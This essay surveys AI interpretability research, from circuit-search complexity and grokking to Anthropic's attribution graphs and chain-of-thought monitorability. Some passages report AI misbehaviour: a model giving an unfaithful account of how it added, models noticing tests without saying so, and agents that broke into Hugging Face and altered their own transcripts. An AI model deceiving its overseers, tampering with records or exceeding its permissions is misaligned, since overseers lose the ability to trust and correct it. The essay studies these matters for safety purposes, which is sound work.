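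The recommendation is still sensible, because useful explanations leave things out. A doctor can blame a fever on an infection without describing most of the cells in the patient's body. Rao also shows that an explanation of a model's behavior on a limited range of inputs can be much simpler than one that covers all of them. A customer refused a loan, for example, mainly wants to know what would have changed her own result.

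The part that a summary omits may turn out to matter. "KataGo judges positions better than any human" accurately summarized nearly every game KataGo had played, but it omitted the program's tendency to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring.

### The search for circuits

Many researchers try to explain a network by finding a *circuit*, a small part of it that produces a particular behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard such searches are. In one version, the searcher gets a network, an input and a size limit, and must find a set of units within that limit that gives the same output as the full network for that input when all the other units are off.

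A hundred units form 2^100 sets, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it, but on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no method finds a circuit quickly in every case. Here "quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

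*Intractable in the worst case* means that any search method will be slow or wrong for some networks. It might still work well on most networks, or on all the ones that people build.

Finding the smallest possible circuit is hard in general even for networks with few layers, and so is finding one that is nearly as small. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every input is harder still, because even checking a candidate is difficult. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why researchers sometimes find circuits that reproduce a network's behaviour on the test inputs but fail on others.

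The travelling-salesman problem is also intractable in the worst case, yet people can find nearly the best route by eye when a flat map has only a few points. Such maps have structure that an arbitrary table of distances lacks. Trained networks may have helpful structure too. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing search methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour.

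They also identified some easier searches. A *quasi-minimal* circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one unit known to be indispensable, though other units may be superfluous. A searcher can find such a circuit by switching units off one at a time until the output changes. The units that were still on just before the last step form the circuit, and the last unit switched off is the indispensable one. This takes no more steps than there are units. The result may not be the shortest explanation, but it gives an engineer at least one place where changing the circuit will change what it does.

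### Yampolskiy's case for unexplainable decisions

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that advanced AI will make some decisions for which no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. Yampolskiy imagines a network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that names the two most important facts is readable but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and could have changed the result. An explanation that lists all hundred facts and every weight is accurate, but it is just a copy of the model and no easier to understand.

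He supports this with a counting argument. There are 2^N strings of N bits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can give every string a shorter description of its own. He says that, in the same way, some decisions can't have an accurate explanation that is simpler than the model and data behind them. But the counting argument doesn't show that the decisions an AI actually makes are among them.

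An AI could avoid the problem by making only decisions that it can explain. Yampolskiy replies that it would then sometimes have to pass over a better decision. This argument is stronger, but its force depends on how often the best decision cannot be explained, which varies by task. In some chess endings, the only winning line takes hundreds of moves that no grandmaster can make sense of, while the AI proof of Erdős problem 1196 fits on a page.

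Yampolskiy also argues that people would fail to understand some accurate explanations. He expects them to be unable to understand concepts that require an IQ above 250, if not much lower, because nobody has scored that high. The number is hard to interpret, since an IQ score compares people with one another and doesn't measure how hard a concept is.

Finally, Yampolskiy points out that people are black boxes too. Experiments on patients with a severed connection between the two halves of the brain show that people often make up explanations for what they have already done. He takes this as support for the idea that every sufficiently complex intelligence is partly unexplainable. Studying the brain directly may not solve the problem, because searches for circuits can be hard there as well. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves that one such search belongs to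 a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be even harder than the NP-complete ones.

People trust surgeons and pilots without reading their brains, relying on training, examinations and past results. They could judge machines the same way, but the same record of success is less reassuring in a machine with an unfamiliar cognitive profile. Long experience has taught us how people fail, for instance when they are tired or have something to gain, and we have rules on working hours and conflicts of interest to guard against it. Such a machine may fail in ways that nobody has thought to guard against.

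### Natural abstractions

Explaining a machine would be much easier if it used the same concepts as people. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has developed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that very different minds will tend to find the same concepts because of how the world is structured.

Weinberg's glass of water shows why this might be true. Hardly any detail of how the molecules move affects anything a metre away, but the temperature affects a thermometer, a hand and a tea bag. It therefore makes sense for a brain or a network with limited memory to predict such effects by keeping track of the temperature and ignoring the molecules.

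*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argues that if the hypothesis were false, an AI could not faithfully represent the meaning of human words, so it could not reliably do what people mean. Interpretability would then offer at best "weak correlative heuristics" that might fail in new situations.

The argument works best for concepts that help predict many different things. It is weaker for concepts useful only for a narrow task, such as judging a chess position, because fewer minds have a reason to learn them. A concept could also be natural but require more memory than a person has.

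### Do networks come to represent the world alike?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as neural networks improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and text are shadows of the same world.

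"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives several reasons to expect networks to represent the world in increasingly similar ways. For example, the more tasks a network must do, the fewer ways of representing the world are good enough for all of them, so networks that do many tasks have less room to differ. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to learn the best representation, if there is one.

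A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a position in space. Positions in two networks aren't directly comparable, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network places close together. They used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the ten pictures that a vision model placed nearest to the picture and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to the caption. The pair's score is the fraction of those ten pictures whose captions are among the ten captions, so three matches give a score of 0.3. The overall score is the average over all pairs. With 1,024 pairs, two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

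Language models that were better at predicting text had internal representations more similar to those of vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks had representations more like one another's. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that representations from different senses may never fully converge, since touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

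Several groups challenged this evidence in 2026. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that a vision model and a language model scored 0.135 for agreement on nearest neighbours with 1,024 pairs, but only 0.008 when the neighbours came from a collection of 15 million. The score didn't drop this way for pairs of vision models or pairs of language models. In a small collection, both models may place a picture of a car near another car because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

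Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can seem more alike by chance. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers allow 2,304, so the larger pair has more chances of a lucky match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs, so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and measured the best match that chance alone produced. After the correction, scores based on the overall arrangement of the inputs mostly stopped rising with network size, but scores based on nearest neighbours kept rising. Gröger and colleagues proposed that networks agree on which inputs are close together but not on how far apart they are.

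Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The ten nearest neighbours among 15 million inputs are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand, so a larger collection tests finer distinctions. If the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection, the score stays roughly stable, as Koepke and colleagues also found. Shi and colleagues also showed that the shuffling correction can remove or reverse a trend when researchers apply it to the best match across layers, but the trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers. They consider it an open question whether the overall arrangements converge.

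*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compares models using the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into one network. Models share many of these links, but Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so this mostly repeats the earlier evidence.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models converge "already overwhelming", though it says there is no consensus on what they converge to. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) holds that nobody can assess the hypothesis until its supporters specify what they are comparing and what counts as the same. The second view seems more reasonable, because the answer has depended on how convergence was measured.

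Even clear convergence would not prove that the networks had found the one true description of the world. They learn from photographs and text that people produced, so they may agree because they share human sources. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises the possibility that some of the agreement reflects spurious correlations.

Agreement between networks would not necessarily make them easier to understand, since two networks can agree and both be opaque. The best evidence of agreement concerns broad categories, such as cars and animals, that people already have words for. Tasks that humans find hard often depend on finer distinctions. For example, knowing that two networks both group eyes together doesn't help anyone find out how they tell a man's retina from a woman's.

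### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, has conjectured that machine concepts become clearer up to a point and then harder for people to understand. Evan Hubinger reported this in 2019 in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, when Olah was at OpenAI. The conjecture has four stages:

- Very simple models are easy to understand, because people can read their few weights directly.
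- Somewhat larger ones are confusing. They lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they make do with muddled substitutes.
- Stronger models have clearer concepts. Olah had found the image network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet, and he expected this trend to continue until about human-level performance.
- Beyond that level, the concepts stay precise but become increasingly alien.

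Olah confirmed in the comments on Hubinger's post that it described his views accurately. Asked about AlphaGo Zero, he said he could only speculate, but thought it must have abstractions that human players lack. He hoped people could still understand them with effort. He expected alien concepts to be extremely useful to anyone who mastered them, but to take more and more work to learn.

Hubinger suggested that the final decline in interpretability might happen only if people do the interpreting unaided. People working with AI assistants might keep up, but they would then depend on the assistants' explanations and need some way to check them.

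Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, found the evidence weak. Image networks may appear to use nearly human concepts, but without knowing how a network builds its concepts, nobody can be confident that they match ours. Filan also pointed out that a mind's concepts can be easy to understand but hard to find. We are all familiar with human concepts, yet neuroscientists can't recover most of them from a brain's wiring. He added that Go players had learned from the moves programs made but not, as far as he knew, from looking inside the programs. Researchers have since extracted concepts from AlphaZero's network and used them to teach chess grandmasters, with some success.

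Another problem with the curve is that it needs a single "human level", an idea Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject. Some of a machine's concepts might already be alien while others are still muddled. The curve is compatible with the Platonic hypothesis, since strong networks might grow more like one another and less like us.

### Does understanding have to fit in a head?

Zador argues that our feeling of understanding comes from compression, by which he means a theory small enough to run in your head. Newton's laws predicted the positions of the planets and also explained them, since the same force pulls the moon towards the earth and an apple to the ground. For most of the history of science, prediction and understanding came together. Zador thinks AI is separating them, because a theory too big for anyone's head may predict just as well.

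On Zador's account, an explanation has to be short and must also give its answers with little work. The recipe for a chess endgame table meets only the first requirement. It has five steps, which anyone can memorise, but nobody can carry them out for seven pieces, so knowing the recipe doesn't help a player choose a move. AlphaZero's training program is similar.

The account may be too strict in requiring one person to grasp the whole theory. Olah expects that researchers could one day turn a neural network into readable code, although the code might be as large as Linux, the operating system's core program. No one can keep all of Linux in mind, but programmers can still understand it because its parts have defined jobs, and someone working on one part can mostly ignore the inside of the others. Humphreys notes that large scientific projects also divide up work so that no single person understands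 all of it, though he considers the opacity of computing very different.

Gabriel Goh, a colleague of Olah's, suggested calling such a translation faithful if it could replace the original network without any loss of accuracy. That is a lower standard than matching the network on every input, so Rao's theorem doesn't rule out a short translation. Whether one exists depends on whether trained networks divide into parts that people can study separately.

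### Checking instead of understanding

If people can check an answer, they may not need to understand how a machine found it. For example, if a machine produced a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproven, a computer could check the proof even if nobody could explain it. This approach works best when answers are hard to find but easy to test. Finding the two large primes whose product is a given number can be very hard, but anyone with a computer can multiply a proposed pair and check the result.

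However, a check confirms only what it tests. A delivery company can add up the distances on a machine's route and see that it is shorter than the old one, but that doesn't show that no shorter route exists. Claims about every possible case are often hard to check this way, as Adolfi and colleagues found for circuits that must match a network on all inputs.

Sometimes the result comes too late. Engineers who design a store for nuclear waste can't wait ten thousand years to see whether it leaks. They can test materials and study old rocks, but they have to reason about whether the findings apply. For other questions, such as how long a prison sentence should be, people don't agree on what a right answer would look like.

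Reasons can also matter even when the answers are accurate. A bank might show that its model predicts loan repayment very well, but a rejected applicant could still fairly ask whether the model had relied on her race, and the bank couldn't answer her by citing the model's accuracy. Such reliance is a real possibility, since the X-ray networks detected race in images where radiologists could not see it.

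The weakest check is to ask whether a person finds the machine's argument convincing. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could use its knowledge of human behaviour to tailor believable but false explanations to particular people. When there is no other way to test an answer, a more capable machine might be harder to check, because it would be better at persuading the people who judge it.

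## Experiments that look inside trained networks

Theory does not settle whether people can explain how a trained network works. Researchers have explained some very small networks almost completely, but only fragments of large ones. In both cases they had to work out, from the trained weights, a method that nobody had designed.

### A network that adds on a clock

Adding modulo 113 is like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112. The count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to do these sums and then worked out how it did them.

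The network had more than 200,000 weights. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. At first it got the training pairs right and the others wrong, which means it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right as well. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

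The method that Nanda's team found places numbers on a circle. It is easier to follow on a clock with only seven hours (*p* = 7), where the correct sum of *a* = 5 and *b* = 4 is 2.

1. Turn each number *n* into a position on the circle, given by cos(2πkn/p) and sin(2πkn/p). Here *k* is the number of times the positions go round as *n* runs through the whole clock. With *k* = 1, the number 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43).
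2. Combine the two positions with the school identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The result is (−0.22, 0.97), which is the position of 2.
3. Give every possible answer *c* the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). For *c* = 2, the bracket is 9 − 2 = 7, a full turn, and the score is 1. For *c* = 3, it is six sevenths of a turn, and the score is about 0.62.
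4. Repeat this for several values of *k*, add up the scores and choose the answer with the highest total.

The network computes the scores in step 3 from the position in step 2, using another identity of the same kind, so it never has to calculate that 5 + 4 is 9.

| Answer *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
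| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

A single wave gives the right answer the highest score, but on a clock with 113 hours the margin would be tiny. With *k* = 1, the right answer would score 1 and an answer that is off by one would score 0.998. More waves widen the gap, because they all peak at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. The network that Nanda's team studied in most detail used five, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If each wave counts equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

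The evidence for this account is unusually good. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in the network's first layer, and later layers made significant use of only five. The combined activity of the neurons closely matched the sines and cosines of step 2, and most single neurons followed just one frequency. The network did no better than guessing when the researchers deleted the five key frequencies, but slightly better than before when they deleted the others. When they replaced the network's scores with a formula fitted to the five waves, the loss on unseen pairs fell to about a fifth of the network's own.

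Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to find out what happened during grokking. The waves built up gradually while the network still gave wrong answers to new pairs. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped later, when training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering.

This network is now hardly opaque. People know which steps produce the answer, and anyone with school trigonometry can see why they work. However, adding on a clock isn't a task that people handle badly. The researchers could also recognise the method because mathematicians had known the trigonometric identities it uses for centuries.

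An explanation of one network may not carry over to the next. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) covers the same kind of transformer trained on other group operations, such as combining shuffles of a set of objects. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how changing the training settings can lead to a different method for the same sums. One simpler type of network used every available frequency, while the transformers used only a few. The paper proposes a more abstract algorithm that all these networks would share. Modular addition is one of the simplest tasks in the field, but researchers were still working to explain it three years after Nanda's paper, when *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) set out to explain why training arrives at waves.

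### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Language models are much harder to study. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They considered its individual neurons hard to interpret because a typical neuron does several unrelated jobs, so they trained a second network to imitate part of the first, using 30 million *features* in place of neurons. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many correspond to something people can name, such as Texas or a rhyme. The researchers named each feature by reading passages in which it was active.

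An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how features influenced one another in producing the answer to one prompt. The researchers work backwards from the answer, delete features that made little difference, and group similar ones together. The graph describes an imitation of Claude, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, the researchers change the matching activity in Claude and see whether the answer changes as they would expect from the graph.

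In their introductory example, Claude has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also shows a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". *ADAG* (2026) notes that researchers have since found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, and automates the labelling and grouping that people had done by hand.

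Some graphs revealed steps that would be hard to guess from the output alone. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it began the new line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined. They had expected Claude to improvise its rhymes because it produces text one token at a time.

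For 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel paths, neither of which carries a one. The first combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The second handles only the last digits, using what is in effect a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the right answer.

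The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. That is the textbook method, but the graph for this longer conversation contained the same two paths as before, so Claude's explanation was not faithful. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do sums as training adjusted its weights. Because these are separate processes, the explanation need not match the method. Measuring how often this happens requires faithfulness tests on many answers, not just one sum.

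### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged what counted as satisfying, so the figure does not mean that the graphs explain a quarter of what Claude does. Even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanism.

Part of the gap arises because the features don't fully reproduce Claude's activity. Wherever they fail, the graph contains an error node, which marks the difference without explaining it. When the team requested malware using words with scrambled spelling, Claude refused, but nobody could trace why because error nodes made up nearly all of the graph for those words.

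The graphs also do not explain *attention*, the mechanism by which a transformer picks out which earlier words to use. In one test, Claude had to say when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph showed that activity on option B led Claude to say "B", but it left out the only interesting step, which was how Claude had recognised 1945 as the right year.

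Lindsey and colleagues say that their most consistent finding was "massive complexity", even for simple prompts. A practised researcher usually needed an hour or two to see the overall picture behind a single short answer, and longer to check it. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) extends the graphs to whole turns of a conversation. In one test, the model received twelve paragraphs of instructions and then eight questions, each of which called for a particular paragraph. For every question, the graph gave that paragraph a larger share of the influence than it had for a neutral question. The method can help researchers find which instruction mattered, but it reveals less about how the model carried it out.

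### From full explanation to practical tools

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote an essay urging more work on interpretability. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes him calling the builders' lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. According to Longterm Wiki, Anthropic's nearer target was to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which would require much less than a full account of a model's methods.

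A few weeks later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the search for detailed mechanisms would probably fail. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect that following neurons will work better for networks. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, somebody could probably have built a far smaller one. A short summary would also leave out the rare cases where simple rules fail, which are often the dangerous ones.

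They also point to weaknesses in earlier results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that a network supposedly relied on, barely changed when researchers filled some of the network's layers with random values. In a language model called BERT, one neuron seemed to respond to a clear pattern, which disappeared when researchers used a different collection of sentences. A team at Google DeepMind spent months finding the neurons behind one task in its 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla, but those neurons performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

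The argument about size holds for the clock network, where a formula with five waves replaced more than 200,000 weights. But a useful account of a language model doesn't have to fit in a paragraph, since programmers understand Linux without keeping all of it in their heads. The poor record is the stronger objection, and some of the field's leading researchers came to agree with much of it.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. In December, Neel Nanda, who had led the work on the clock network, and his colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. Instead, they would choose practical safety problems, try the simplest method first,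 and add complexity only if it failed. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gives the example of an Anthropic study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed that it was being tested. Steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the network's activity to strengthen or weaken a tendency, was more useful in that study than more elaborate methods. Hendrycks and Hiscott had recommended this general approach, which works with patterns across many neurons and doesn't require a map of the connections between them.

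Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved in this direction, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main aim used to be to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, but over the past year it has turned towards work that could help safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the text contains less of the reasoning, people who want to catch misbehaviour have to look at the activity inside the model.

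The change of aims has critics too. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody can foresee how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and that Newton could not have predicted what mechanics would do for the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that if researchers judge every method by whether it beats a simple baseline, the methods that survive will be the ones that do, whether or not they produce understanding. This matters to anyone who wants to know how machines do things that people can't, because a detector can work very well and still leave the machine's methods as opaque as before.

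### The best results on large models

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for turning a network's activity into sentences. The method starts with two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a list of numbers from inside the model and writes a description in English. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original, which encourages the first copy to include the information the second needs.

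Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers checked such cases with independent methods. They also ran a contest in which AI agents tried to find what was wrong with a model deliberately made to misbehave. Agents using the new method did better than those using other tools.

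However, the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a false sentence can remain if it doesn't make the reconstruction worse. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the tool may describe thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace which activity produced which words. The independent checks answer this objection for the cases Anthropic published, but anyone who relies on a new description without checking it is relying on one opaque network to describe another.

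A related tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning, partly because it discards noisy readings that had distorted the average. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

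Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire is much more optimistic about the old aim. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the evidence that neurons do several unrelated jobs.

People could understand almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata finds that they can understand 99% to 100% of them after later improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. He says that he and his colleagues can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights. If so, Olah's confusing middle stage may come more from poor design than from weak models, and researchers could study networks directly, without an imitation and its error nodes.

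testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, gives some of Goodfire's figures. Discarding the weakest 92% of neuron activity in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9%, and automatically written descriptions of neurons predicted when they would be active. The same post points out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether this holds for their models, whose designs are secret, though it expects some of the work to carry over. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also only a start. In the clock network, someone could label every neuron with its frequency and still not know how the network adds, because the method lies in how the waves combine.

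An emergency in July 2026 suggests that these tools were far from routine use. AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI trying to establish what had happened. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, and that the agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. METR's 91-page report never uses the word "interpretability". The investigators could not question the main model involved. Henry concludes that the model seemed unreadable because nobody had read it, though he accepts that the tools for reading such a long episode are still immature.

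### Several explanations for one network

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the chance matches that occur among so many measurements. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability research has the same problem. Several of its methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

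Several incompatible explanations may fit a network even when it has learned something. Suppose a network turns on a lamp when exactly one of two switches is on. It may check that at least one switch is on and then rule out the case where both are. Or it may check for "first on, second off" and for "first off, second on", and accept either. Both accounts give the right output for all four settings, so a researcher can't tell from the outputs which is correct. Looking inside may help, since only the first account needs a part that detects when both switches are on. But a large network may contain parts that fit each account, and a researcher who looks for evidence of only one will probably find it.

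Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, test it against stated alternatives and report how uncertain it is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more confident in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand, and that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. The two positions are compatible, because that question can have a definite answer even if current methods often get it wrong.

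This objection is weak against the explanation of the clock network. That explanation made exact predictions about the network's weights, its neurons and the effects of deleting parts of it, and the fitted formula could replace the network's own scores. A rival explanation would have to match all of these results. Similar networks do learn different methods, but those are different networks. Two descriptions of the same network can also both be right if one is more abstract.

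The Claude graphs are more open to doubt. When the researchers replaced Texas with California, Claude answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the state matters to the answer, since a purely memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced that change. But some of the team's other experiments needed unusually strong changes. To make Claude give a synonym instead of an opposite, for example, the researchers had to raise the relevant features to six times their usual activity. They also typically tried a change at several layers and used the layer where it had the largest effect. Tests like these show that the features *can* change the answer, but they are weaker evidence that Claude normally uses them as the graph depicts.

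### Superhuman abilities

Both worked cases involve sums that a schoolchild can do, and this is typical. Lindsey and colleagues say that their examples are a biased sample, shaped by what their tools could detect. Their medical example used textbook symptoms of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. Claude represented the diagnosis internally before suggesting what to ask the patient next. When the researchers suppressed that representation, Claude suggested asking about a symptom of gallbladder disease instead. A doctor would have considered the same two possibilities. Such cases show that interpretable steps exist in a large model, but not how common they are.

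Researchers can also check their own work in easy cases. For sums of two numbers below 100, the Anthropic team charted features' activity on all 10,000 possible pairs and found mistakes in labels they had given by reading examples. They had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5" when it meant "6 plus 9". Nobody can draw such a chart for the features that a model uses to choose a promising line of proof, and a person may not recognise the right label even with the evidence in view. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) likewise note in their survey of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that AI systems and people use different representations and do different tasks.

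The researchers in the Claude study found one small part of an ability that most people lack. The "6 plus 9" feature also becomes active outside arithmetic exercises, such as just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count up from 1959, so the year that comes next is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. In a table of astronomical observations, the same "6 plus 9" feature helped predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45.

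People are much worse than language models at guessing the next token, and these examples suggest part of the reason. Hardly anyone reading a citation knows when the journal began, and fewer still would do the arithmetic needed to guess the year. The model combines an obscure fact with a simple sum, and each step makes sense once somebody points it out. But this is only one of an unknown number of mechanisms, and the researchers do not know how Claude recognises that a citation calls for addition.

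The machine's method in this case is made of familiar parts, and people fail because they lack the knowledge or would never bother. Other superhuman abilities may be different. The concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero helped grandmasters find better moves, but nobody could put some of them into words. Claude's contribution to the Riemann proof is hard to explain for another reason: it emerged from months of work with Alpöge, and a 2025-style attribution graph explains one token at a time.

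The explanation of the clock network meets Goh's standard of faithfulness, since it can replace the network without losing accuracy. In the networks for chess, Go and hurricane tracks, researchers have at best identified some of the parts.

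## Tests of what models say about their own reasoning

Tracing one short answer through a language model's features can take a researcher hours. It is much quicker to read a reasoning model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it works towards an answer before giving it. If that text were faithful, meaning that it named what caused the answer, builders could learn from it how the model solved a problem. Claude's mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59 is a reason for caution, although Claude gave it after answering, not while working.

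### Why long problems pass through the text

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations published a joint statement, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). It calls readable reasoning a useful but fragile opportunity for AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever were among those who endorsed it.

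Their main argument comes from the design of the transformer, which sends each token up through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use what lower layers worked out for earlier tokens, but not what higher layers worked out. A model with 60 layers can therefore carry out a chain of only about 60 dependent steps before it has to write something down. Each token it writes goes back in at the bottom, so the chain can continue. The chain of thought stores intermediate results for the model, as paper does for a person multiplying ten-digit numbers.

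Korbak and colleagues conclude that on hard enough tasks, models have to write out some of their reasoning. On easier tasks they often do so too, but don't need to. The argument applies to work with many sequential steps, such as a long proof, but not to the networks that tell a man's retina from a woman's, which finish in a single pass and write nothing.

Even on hard tasks, a model's written reasoning may be incomplete, and the model could in principle give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues expect the reasoning to be readable by default, because models first learn language from human writing. They warn that this could change if builders rely more on training that rewards only correct answers, grade the reasoning itself, or adopt designs that reason without words. They ask developers to measure how readable the reasoning is, publish the results, and consider them when deciding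 what to train and release.

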